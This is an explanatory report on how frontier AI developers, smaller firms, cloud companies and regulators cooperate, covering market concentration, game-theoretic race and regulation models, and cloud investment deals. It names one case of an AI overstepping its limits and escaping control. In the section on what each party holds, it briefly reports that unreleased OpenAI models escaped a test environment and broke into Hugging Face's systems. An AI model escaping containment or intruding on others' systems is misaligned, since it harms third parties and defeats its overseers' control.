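# How large AI developers, smaller firms and regulators cooperate on building and overseeing generative AI

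## The parties, what each has, and the ways they can be joined

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. A few very large companies train the models, and thousands of smaller firms build products on them. Public authorities oversee both, though they usually know less about a model than the company that built it. Each party has something the others need, so they cooperate in several ways. A cloud company may invest in a developer and supply it with computing power, and rival developers may warn one another about attacks. A government laboratory can test a model before its public release, or a regulator can let a start-up try a product under supervision.

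A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clear examples. Smaller firms include start-ups, small model developers and the many companies that adapt or use a model someone else trained.

### From chips to a hospital ward

Building a generative AI model starts with chips and data. Training a large model requires many thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy the chips, put them in data centres and rent out the capacity. The data comes from the web, publishers and specialists such as Scale AI, which prepares and labels training examples.

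Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts the training data well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying for the training, so most frontier developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. The customer's software sends a request over an API (application programming interface), and the developer's machines run the model and return an answer. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and others can download, run and alter them. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers released 45 through an API and withheld the training code for 80.

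The general model still has to be turned into a product. For example, a hypothetical firm of 40 people sells an assistant for hospital doctors. It rents a frontier developer's model through the API, connects it to patient records and a drug database, writes the standing instructions, and has clinicians check the answers against past cases. A hospital buys the assistant and becomes its deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The last party is the patient, who had no say in how the assistant was built, bought or used.

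The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for three of these positions, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists as the provider of the general-purpose model, the provider of the system and the deployer. Under the definition that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies to AI incidents, a provider is whoever develops a system and puts it into service "under its own name or trademark", whatever its size. The 40-person firm did not train the model and cannot inspect it, but it is the system provider because its name is on the assistant.

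Real supply chains are more complicated than this. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business ties from more than 13,000 public documents, which after filtering gave a network of 4,520 organisations. Many fill several roles at once. Google, for example, rents out computing power, trains models and sells applications. Investment can also be circular, with one company investing in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first.

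### How few firms, and how far ahead

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Frontier developers use a smaller share. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for five leading developers in December 2025 (an H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip). That is a little over a third of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million. OpenAI (1.7 million) and Google DeepMind (1.6 million) had the most, though the estimates have wide error margins. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, partly from companies that train competing models.

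Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Revenue is even more concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI receive about 89% of the revenue of 34 AI start-ups tracked by the news site The Information, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. The sample excludes Google and Meta, which are not start-ups, and OpenAI must give Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI's combined run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a year) at about $105 billion by August 2026. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the two companies' AI revenue, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

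The relevant market for the 40-person firm is the one for models that businesses use through an API. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* gives 2025 shares of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, based on figures from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares. One divided by the index is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would make a market just as concentrated. With Menlo's figures, that number is between three and four.

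Cen and colleagues compute the same index for the model-related part of their network and find apparently much milder concentration, equivalent to about 28 equal companies out of 1,204. But they count documented ties rather than money, so a small research partnership can weigh as much as a contract worth billions. They expect revenue figures would show more concentration. Even by their measure, the best-connected tenth of companies accounts for about 80% of the ties, and concentration has risen gradually since the end of 2023 while new companies kept joining.

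The leaders have a smaller lead in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The gap grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model (Kimi's was 64 days at release), and it excludes models that developers keep in-house.

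The gap is longer on other measures. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its composite capability index, and six to seven months on cybersecurity alone. An earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Developers can tune a model towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work such as reading hospital notes.

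Customers already divide their business between open-weight and closed models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* covers a marketplace where software developers reach models from many suppliers. It reports that in the week of 23 November 2026 open-weight models handled 78% of traffic, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), while closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the spending. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the wider market may well lean more towards closed models. Price is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A small firm can therefore switch to an open-weight model, though it may lose some months of progress by doing so.

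### What each party holds, and what it fears

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how knowledge is divided along the chain. Developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not what customers will do with them. The firms in the middle are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they tailor the model for the settings where harm occurs. Users know their own work best but may never hear of a fault that someone upstream has found. Commercial secrecy explains part of this. In other cases, the firm that created a risk does not know it did, or the risk appears only when two firms' components interact. A duty to pass on information would help where secrecy is the problem but do little in the other two cases, where someone needs to test the assembled product.

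Frontier developers hold the weights, their own test results, and records of misuse and accidents across very large numbers of users. One company's accident can also affect another's machines, as in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents on the case. Developers fear that thieves will take the weights and that rivals will copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. They also fear delay. Anthropic, for example, must pay for billions of dollars of computing power while its customers can leave at any time, according to its share-sale filing (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.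 The cloud companies that supply such computing power hold the machines and much of the capital, and risk being left with idle data centres if a big tenant fails.

Smaller model developers have specialised models and are often willing to publish weights. They worry that the largest companies will write common standards that only those companies can afford to meet. Firms that adapt models have specialist knowledge (how a ward works, which mistakes a tired doctor will miss) and see errors that never show up in a developer's tests. They fear becoming dependent on the developer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how developers that bundle tools and deployment services with a model can lock customers in. A developer could also read its customers' error reports and launch its own medical assistant. Only the hospital learns whether the advice helped the patient, and it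 fears lawsuits and breaches of confidentiality if it tells anyone.

Public testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have expertise in dangerous capabilities and can draw on classified information about attackers, which they cannot freely share with a company's engineers. Where developers give them access voluntarily, a harsh public report could lead developers to refuse it next time. Sector regulators, such as those for medicines or banking, have the legal power to keep a product off the market and long experience of how products fail in their field, but few staff who know how models work. Relying on industry for that expertise exposes them to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated firms. Competition authorities can demand documents and stop agreements between rivals. They worry that collaboration on safety could "mask what might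 be an anticompetitive alliance", as Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) puts it.

### Building together and overseeing together

In joint development, the parties pool money, chips, data or access to weights to make something. In joint oversight, they pool information or authority to find faults and limit harm, as when developers exchange threat reports or a laboratory tests an unreleased model. The difference matters most between competitors, who can tell each other about a new way of getting past safeguards without discussing prices. Brookings asks that safety work not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition. One arrangement can still combine development and oversight. A cloud contract may include security conditions, and a sandbox (a supervised programme for trying out a product) helps a firm finish its product while the regulator learns how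 to supervise it.

Eight institutional forms cover most of what the parties use or propose. The entries give the usual case.

| Form | Who joins | What binds them | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral contract | Two organisations, such as a developer and a customer | The agreed terms | Either side, in court or by cutting off service or payment |
| Industry body | Competing firms that the body admits | Membership rules and any agreement the members sign | The body, by expulsion; members, if they signed a contract |
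| Shared public facility | A public funder, an operator, and the researchers and firms they accept | Conditions of funding and use | The funder or operator, by withdrawing access |
| Government testing agreement | A developer and a public testing body | A mostly voluntary agreement with secrecy terms | Hardly anyone, beyond the secrecy terms; either side can leave |
| Code of practice | Firms that choose to sign | The signature, and any legal duty behind the code | The regulator, through that legal duty |
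| Sandbox | A firm and a regulator | An agreed plan, and the law that still applies | The regulator, by ending the trial or using its ordinary powers |
| Supervised private verifier | A developer, a verifier and the public body that supervises the verifier | A contract, and the conditions of any licence | The public body against the verifier; against the developer only if a statute allows |
| Statute | Everyone in its scope, willing or not | The law itself | Regulators and courts, and sometimes injured people |

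Brookings finds a purely voluntary code weak because the least careful participant sets the level of protection and nobody can punish a breach. It prefers bodies like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates parts of the US financial industry and is supervised by a federal agency.

### Where the 40-person firm comes in

The firm's first arrangements are bilateral contracts, one as a customer and one as a supplier. It accepts the developer's standard API terms, which a customer of its size can seldom change. Then it signs a contract with the hospital, which will want promises about accuracy that the developer never made to the firm.

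If the assistant counts as a high-risk system under the AI Act, the law adds to the first of those contracts. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the information flow for a hiring tool, and the model developer's role would be the same for a medical one. The developer must publish a summary of its training data and give the firm specified facts about the model. If it has signed the EU's code of practice, it supplies those facts on a standard form. The firm has to bargain for anything more, such as error rates on questions about drug doses.

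Some forms of cooperation do not involve the firm directly. It cannot join the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body in which the largest developers exchange threat information, and government testers examine the developer's model rather than the assistant. The firm learns of a warning from either source only if the developer passes it on. In principle, it could apply for a place in a regulator's sandbox or for time on a public computing facility, or pay a private verifier for a certificate to show to hospitals. Each of these takes staff time, and perhaps only two of its 40 people deal with regulation. If it joined other small buyers to bargain with the developer, competition law would apply to that agreement too.

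Switching to an open-weight model would change the firm's position more than any of these. The firm could run Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo on machines it controls, keep patient records away from the developer, and avoid the risk of changes to the API terms. It would also have to watch for new attacks and faults itself, because the model's developer can't repair a downloaded copy. If a hospital refused Chinese models, the firm would be left with Ergo, which lags by about six months instead of three. Medical-device and data-protection laws apply to the firm whichever model it picks.

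## Why firms that would gain from cooperating often do not

Suppose two frontier developers are each close to releasing a model. Each can test it fully, which takes months, or rush it out. If both test, customers trust the products and neither developer falls behind. But a developer that rushes while its rival is still testing can take many of the rival's customers. So both may rush, even though each would have preferred that they both test.

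### A game between two developers

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In this example, invented numbers show what each outcome is worth to a developer, counting sales, reputation and the risk of an accident. If both developers test, each gets 6. If one rushes and the other tests, the one that rushes gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both rush, each gets 3.

If its rival tests, a developer gets 8 by rushing and 6 by testing. If its rival rushes, the developer gets 3 by rushing and 0 by testing. Rushing is better in both cases (game theorists call it a dominant strategy), so both developers rush and get 3 each, although they would each get 6 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because a developer that believes its rival's promise to test still gains 2 by rushing.

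If a regulator catches a rushing developer with probability q and fines it F, rushing costs the developer qF on average. Testing then becomes the better choice once qF is above 2 if the rival tests, or above 3 if the rival rushes.

| What the developers do | No penalty | q = 0.25, F = 10 (qF = 2.5) | q = 0.25, F = 16 (qF = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| One rushes, the other tests | 8 and 0 | 5.5 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
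| Both rush | 3 and 3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and −1 |

With a fine of 10, the game has two stable outcomes. Either both developers test or both rush, and in each case neither gains by switching alone. A developer therefore needs assurance that its rival will test. If p is the probability that the rival will test, testing is the better choice when p is greater than 3 − qF, which is 50% in this example. This threshold rises to 90% when qF is 2.1 and falls to 10% when qF is 2.9. With a fine of 16, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

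The regulator could also keep the fine at 10 and catch 40% of offenders instead of 25%. If it catches only 10%, the fine has to exceed 30, five times what a developer earns when both test, and some firms couldn't pay it.

The game assumes two identical developers that know each other's payoffs, a regulator that never fines the innocent, and no option between full testing and rushing. It ignores harm to patients and other outsiders, so even the outcome worth 6 to each developer may involve too little testing for the public. It also has only one round, while real developers release models repeatedly and can punish a rival later. Suppose each developer tests until the other rushes, and rushes from then on. Even without a fine, this threat is enough to keep both testing if each values a round at 40% or more of the one before. If rushing goes unnoticed for two rounds, the figure rises to about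 63%.

### Assurance between rivals

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, put the same choice in general form. All three were then at OpenAI. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and it does so when the expected value of cooperating, given its estimate of what the other will do, exceeds the expected value of not cooperating. Five things make that likelier:

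- greater confidence that the other company will cooperate (p in the game above)
- more to gain from mutual cooperation (the 6)
- less to lose from cooperating alone (the 0)
- less to gain from exploiting a cooperative rival (the 8)
- a worse result when nobody cooperates (the 3)

A fine affects the last two. Reducing what a company loses by cooperating alone gets less attention but can matter a lot. If, in the game with a fine of 10, a developer that tests when its rival does not gets 0.4 instead of 0, perhaps because some hospitals buy only tested models, the confidence it needs that its rival will test falls from 50% to about 17%.

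A company that shows it trusts another also gives that company more reason to trust it in return, and showing distrust has the opposite effect. Askell and colleagues add that companies can cut safety work unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences, and that a vague agreement makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken it. They expect companies that deal with each other repeatedly to cooperate more easily than they would in a one-round game, unless AI advances so fast that there is effectively only one round.

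*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race in which each company chooses safe or unsafe development every round. Unsafe development advances a company 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brings a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Its only drawback is a growing private risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that the developer in second or third place may be the hardest to bring into an agreement, although company boards may behave differently from participants in an experiment.

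### Races with a prize for coming first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity between the teams.

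When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a level of precaution s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1 (full precaution). Here e is the enmity between teams, n is the number of teams, and μ is how much skill counts relative to cutting corners. With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams leads them to take full precautions. A higher μ also lowers the risk.

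These results depend on the race having a single finish line and a prize worth cutting corners for. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that the second firm into a market sometimes does better than the first. Raschka measured a gap of about three months between closed and open-weight models, which seems to fit a perpetual race better. But leaders are tempted to take more risk when rivals are close, so the small gap doesn't make the race safer.

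Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives two reasons for labs to move fast. A faster lab has better odds of winning the commercial prize. It also bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would ruin its rivals too. In Gan's calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs adopted a common limit on the share of computing power spent on capability research, set to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months.

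Most of the haste comes from the contest for the prize, at least in the main case. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit. If the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. These shares depend on which of the two motives is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second. The 75% is a judgement that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight. A more useful result is that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than from a rule that binds everyone.

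Adding labs generally makes matters worse in both models. In Gan's, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows, provided the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues find one exception. Adding teams can reduce the risk if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

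After several heads of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined whether companies can restrain themselves without a regulator. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Of the two patterns, racing and restraint, only racing is stable when this risk is low, both are stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. The risk of disaster works much like qF in the two-developer game, and the middle range again calls for assurance. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out racing.

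*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It concludes that the risk of a catastrophe may not deter racing, however large the loss, because every player would suffer it. The two models differ on whether a firm's own restraint makes the catastrophe less likely. If a rival would trigger it anyway, the firm suffers the same loss whether it races or not, so the loss gives it no reason to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm does reduce the danger by slowing down, as long as the other firm doesn't overtake it. Which model fits better depends partly on how many developers are close to the front, and the followers are not far behind the leaders in capability.

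### Secrecy about capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk of disaster can rise when rivals know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. In their example with two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% when nobody knows any capabilities to 67% when everyone knows them all.

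Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite, assuming that a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release, as often happens with real AI models. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly.

The two results are compatible. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and can't punish anyone, so learning who is ahead only intensifies the race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other, so information makes cheating less profitable. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. If developers agree to test their models, they need evidence that the others have run the tests. If they agree to slow down, they need to know about each other's unreleased models, which is also what a competitor would most like to find out.

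In Gan's model, if every lab instead published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added. All of them would then slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, labs hold some research back, and foreign rivals can read them too.

### Regulators and users as players

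So far q and F have been given, but somebody has to choose them. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) treats regulation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and expects the follower to make its best reply. A regulator that leads would choose q and F by working out how developers would respond. For example, if the largest fine a court would uphold is 10, the regulator needs to catch more than 30% of rushing developers for testing to dominate.

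Zhang and colleagues want the regulator to lead in medicine, finance, self-driving cars and military uses, and for any system above a set level of capability. In ordinary consumer uses, where a mistake such as a poor shopping recommendation does little harm, they would let companies move first and have the regulator respond. They don't solve the game for a real industry. A regulator can work backwards only if it knows roughly how much a developer gains by rushing, and developers have little reason to disclose that.

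Regulators also have costs and temptations. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) includes them in a three-sided model with developers and users. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that pay well spread through a population. Users adopt an AI system or refuse it, developers comply with safety rules or ignore them, and regulators enforce the rules or look away. (A regulator might also delegate the checking to private auditors.)

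*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) assigns payoffs to this game. A developer gets 4 when users adopt its system. It loses 0.5 by complying with the rules, or 1.5 if regulators catch it breaking them. The developer therefore does better by complying if regulators enforce more than a third of the time. But regulators lose 0.5 by enforcing, plus another 0.5 when they punish an offender. A government can reward them for catching offenders, but the reward must be above 1 for them to gain from it. Once developers comply, however, regulators have no offenders to catch and can no longer earn the reward, so they have a reason to enforce less.

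The other solution in *Trust AI Regulation?* is for users to adopt AI only when regulators have a record of enforcing the rules. In Buscemi's version, regulators gain 4 when people use AI, for example through taxes on sales, and would lose this if they were lax. Enforcement is then worthwhile for regulators even if every developer complies, provided it costs 0.5 rather than 5.

Buscemi and colleagues also had two language models play all three roles. The models were generally less trusting and less cooperative than the theory predicts. In the one-round games, making trust depend on the regulator's record helped with GPT-4o but led to little trust with Mistral Large. This is weak evidence about real regulators, but it shows that the good outcome depends heavily on how players respond.

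Users can hardly react to a regulator's record if they don't know it. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) therefore adds journalists and other commentators who investigate both developers and regulators. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as checking a system less often as one keeps using it, and warns that companies can shift more and more risk onto users who stop checking.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, look at a company that can produce true or false information. Producing true information pays when

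y(R + L) + zF(1 + α) > C.

Here y is the share of users who adopt the information, R the revenue from true information, L the loss of reputation from false information, and C the extra cost of getting things right. The share of regulators who act is z, F is the reward they give an honest company (not a fine, as it was above), and αF is the penalty for a dishonest one. If users give up on AI information because too much of it is false, y falls towards zero and the market's part of the incentive disappears, so the incentive has to come from regulation. Li and colleagues conclude that regulation and market pressure must pass certain thresholds together. If anything, their model overstates the market's incentive, since a company in it earns nothing from false information that users believe.

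### A developer and the firm that adapts its model

Most smaller firms build on the developer's model rather than race the developer, like the 40-person firm with its hospital assistant, and the two need each other's work. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this relationship. A general-purpose developer and a specialist first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the model to some level of performance, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further. In one illustration, the developer brings performance to 21, the specialist raises it to 25, and they split revenue of 25 into 20 and 5.

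A specialist will improve the model, sell it as it is, or stay out, depending on its costs and the revenue in its field. The specialist and the developer can agree to share profits even when their costs differ greatly, because the specialist can refuse the deal. The 40-person firm has less bargaining power than such a specialist, because it accepts standard terms and the developer has thousands of other customers.

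*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) applies the model to safety and adds a regulator that can set a minimum level for either company. Suppose the product's revenue equals its final safety level, and the two companies split that revenue equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety level reaches 0.50 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

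Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current 0.50. The developer can cut its own safety work to zero, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist does so and is left with a profit of about 0.005, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule therefore lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49 and raises the developer's profit to 0.245.

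Safety can fall by more than 0.01. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, at worst by about a quarter. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies also agree on a new split after the rule is introduced. The developer then gets about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit.

They prove that some such minimum exists whenever the following conditions hold:

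- Safety is the only quality that matters, and more of it brings in more revenue.
- Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds (they expect similar cost curves to give the same result).
- Both companies receive some of the revenue.
- The rule applies only to the specialist, and its minimum is slightly below the level the product would have reached anyway.

A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way. Laufer and colleagues find the effect again in computer simulations that also include performance, when weak rules are aimed mainly at the specialist. They have no data from real companies. The specialist in the model can also pay to replace any safety work the developer skips. The 40-person firm can add checks around a model but can't retrain it, so it might have to give up the product instead. But a real developer sells to many industries, and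 its other customers may notice if it cuts back on safety.

Regulating both companies gives a much better result. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A simple promise wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. The developer expects this and does less from the start. A rule that binds both companies makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

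### Free-riding on safety research

Even when developers are not in a hurry, each has a reason to leave safety research to the others. A developer that finds a better way to detect dangerous requests pays for the work, but once it publishes the method, everyone can use it. Suppose the research costs 5 and is worth 3 to each of three developers, or 9 in total. A developer that pays alone loses 2, so each waits for another to go first. If they split the cost equally, each would come out about 1.3 ahead.

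Keeping a safety method secret would let its developer earn more from it, for instance by selling a safer product. But rivals' models would stay less safe, and an accident with one of them could hurt the whole industry. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes joint safety research as one way to avoid a race to the bottom. With joint research, companies don't wait for someone else to pay, provided that a company can't stay out and still get the results. Some free-riding is sensible for small firms. A forty-person medical firm can't repeat a frontier developer's research, and patients are better off if the firm uses that research for free.

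### Commercial reasons for safety

One objection is that unsafe products are bad for business, because customers leave, injured people sue and regulators step in. Askell and colleagues accept that these pressures work in many industries. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because the law and the market penalize their failures. Employees and managers also often want to avoid harm for its own sake.

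The models already incorporate part of the objection. In the two-developer game, both companies earn more when both test, and in Laufer's model every improvement in safety brings in revenue. The companies still do too little to improve safety because each receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the objection more strongly, because its firms hold back for profit alone when the danger to their own business is high enough.

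Evidence from actual AI companies is thin and hard to interpret. Askell and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which called for regulation of facial recognition, and in 2026 the heads of several leading developers backed slower development. This could mean that they want safety and need a rule to bind their rivals, but critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also casts doubt on developers' commitment to safety, citing safety researchers who left leading laboratories in 2024 saying that release dates had taken priority over safety. The objection depends on how many sales a developer gains by being safer, and none of this evidence measures that.

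Commercial pressure probably works best on faults that a customer can see and trace. If the hospital assistant keeps getting drug doses wrong, the hospital will notice, and the 40-person firm will lose the contract or change its supplier. This pressure works less well when the victim isn't a customer, as when someone uses a model to attack a third party's computers. And in a very large disaster, a company can't lose more than it owns, which may be far less than the damage.

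## Investment, cloud and access deals between large and small firms

Most joint development of generative AI runs on contracts between two companies, such as a cloud company and a developer, because they can write down what each owes and stop paying or supplying if the other defaults. Cooperation between rival developers is harder because they have little reason to trust each other's promises. In the largest contracts, a cloud company provides a developer with money and chips. Far more contracts are between a developer and the firms that build on its model, such as the 40-person firm with its hospital assistant.

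### How a cloud deal works

In a typical deal, the cloud company buys shares in the developer, and the developer promises to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. Suppose the cloud company invests $5 billion, the developer must spend $4 billion of it on computing, and supplying that computing costs the cloud company $2.5 billion. The cloud company then holds $5 billion of shares at a net cost of $3.5 billion, and reports $4 billion of extra sales. The developer gets scarce computing power and $1 billion to spend as it likes.

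Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three such deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it risked little because it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner defaulted.

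Critics call this circular, and The Decoder points out that it works only while AI revenue keeps pace with the spending. Amazon, for example, had already invested about $8 billion in Anthropic when it agreed in April 2026 to add $5 billion, plus up to $20 billion if Anthropic meets commercial milestones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Deepens Anthropic Ties With Up to $25 Billion Investment*. In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Even if Amazon pays in full, its total investment would cover less than a third of that, and the rest would have to come from customers and other investors.

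The partners also negotiate when and where the developer sells its models. FTC staff found that at least one contract effectively stopped a developer from releasing a model through its own API before it was available on the partner's cloud, and from keeping substantially better models for its own API. Such parity clauses protect the cloud company's sales, but they also help small customers get new models promptly from a cloud they already use.

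A cloud company may have some influence over how the developer is run. At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of the developer's important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years.

The partners also learn from each other. Some contracts let engineers work inside the other company, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical know-how. Another cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. This practice is called distillation, and developers usually forbid their customers to do it.

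### The deals as they stand

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The two companies loosened their ties again in April 2026. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud, but they still launch first on Microsoft's unless Microsoft doesn't support the features they need. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own, but the total is now capped, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft and OpenAI Announce Revised Alliance, Loosening Exclusive Ties* (2026).

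Exclusivity had already caused a dispute. According to press reports relayed by Quartz (2026), Microsoft considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over their $50 billion agreement. Amazon now backs both leading start-ups. It agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI two months before its latest deal with Anthropic (The Next Web, *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*).

Anthropic buys computing capacity from several clouds at once. It has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Amazon commitment runs to 2036 and the other two to 2033, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Google also funds Anthropic and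 can tie $30 billion of that funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets and the chip prices in the published contracts.

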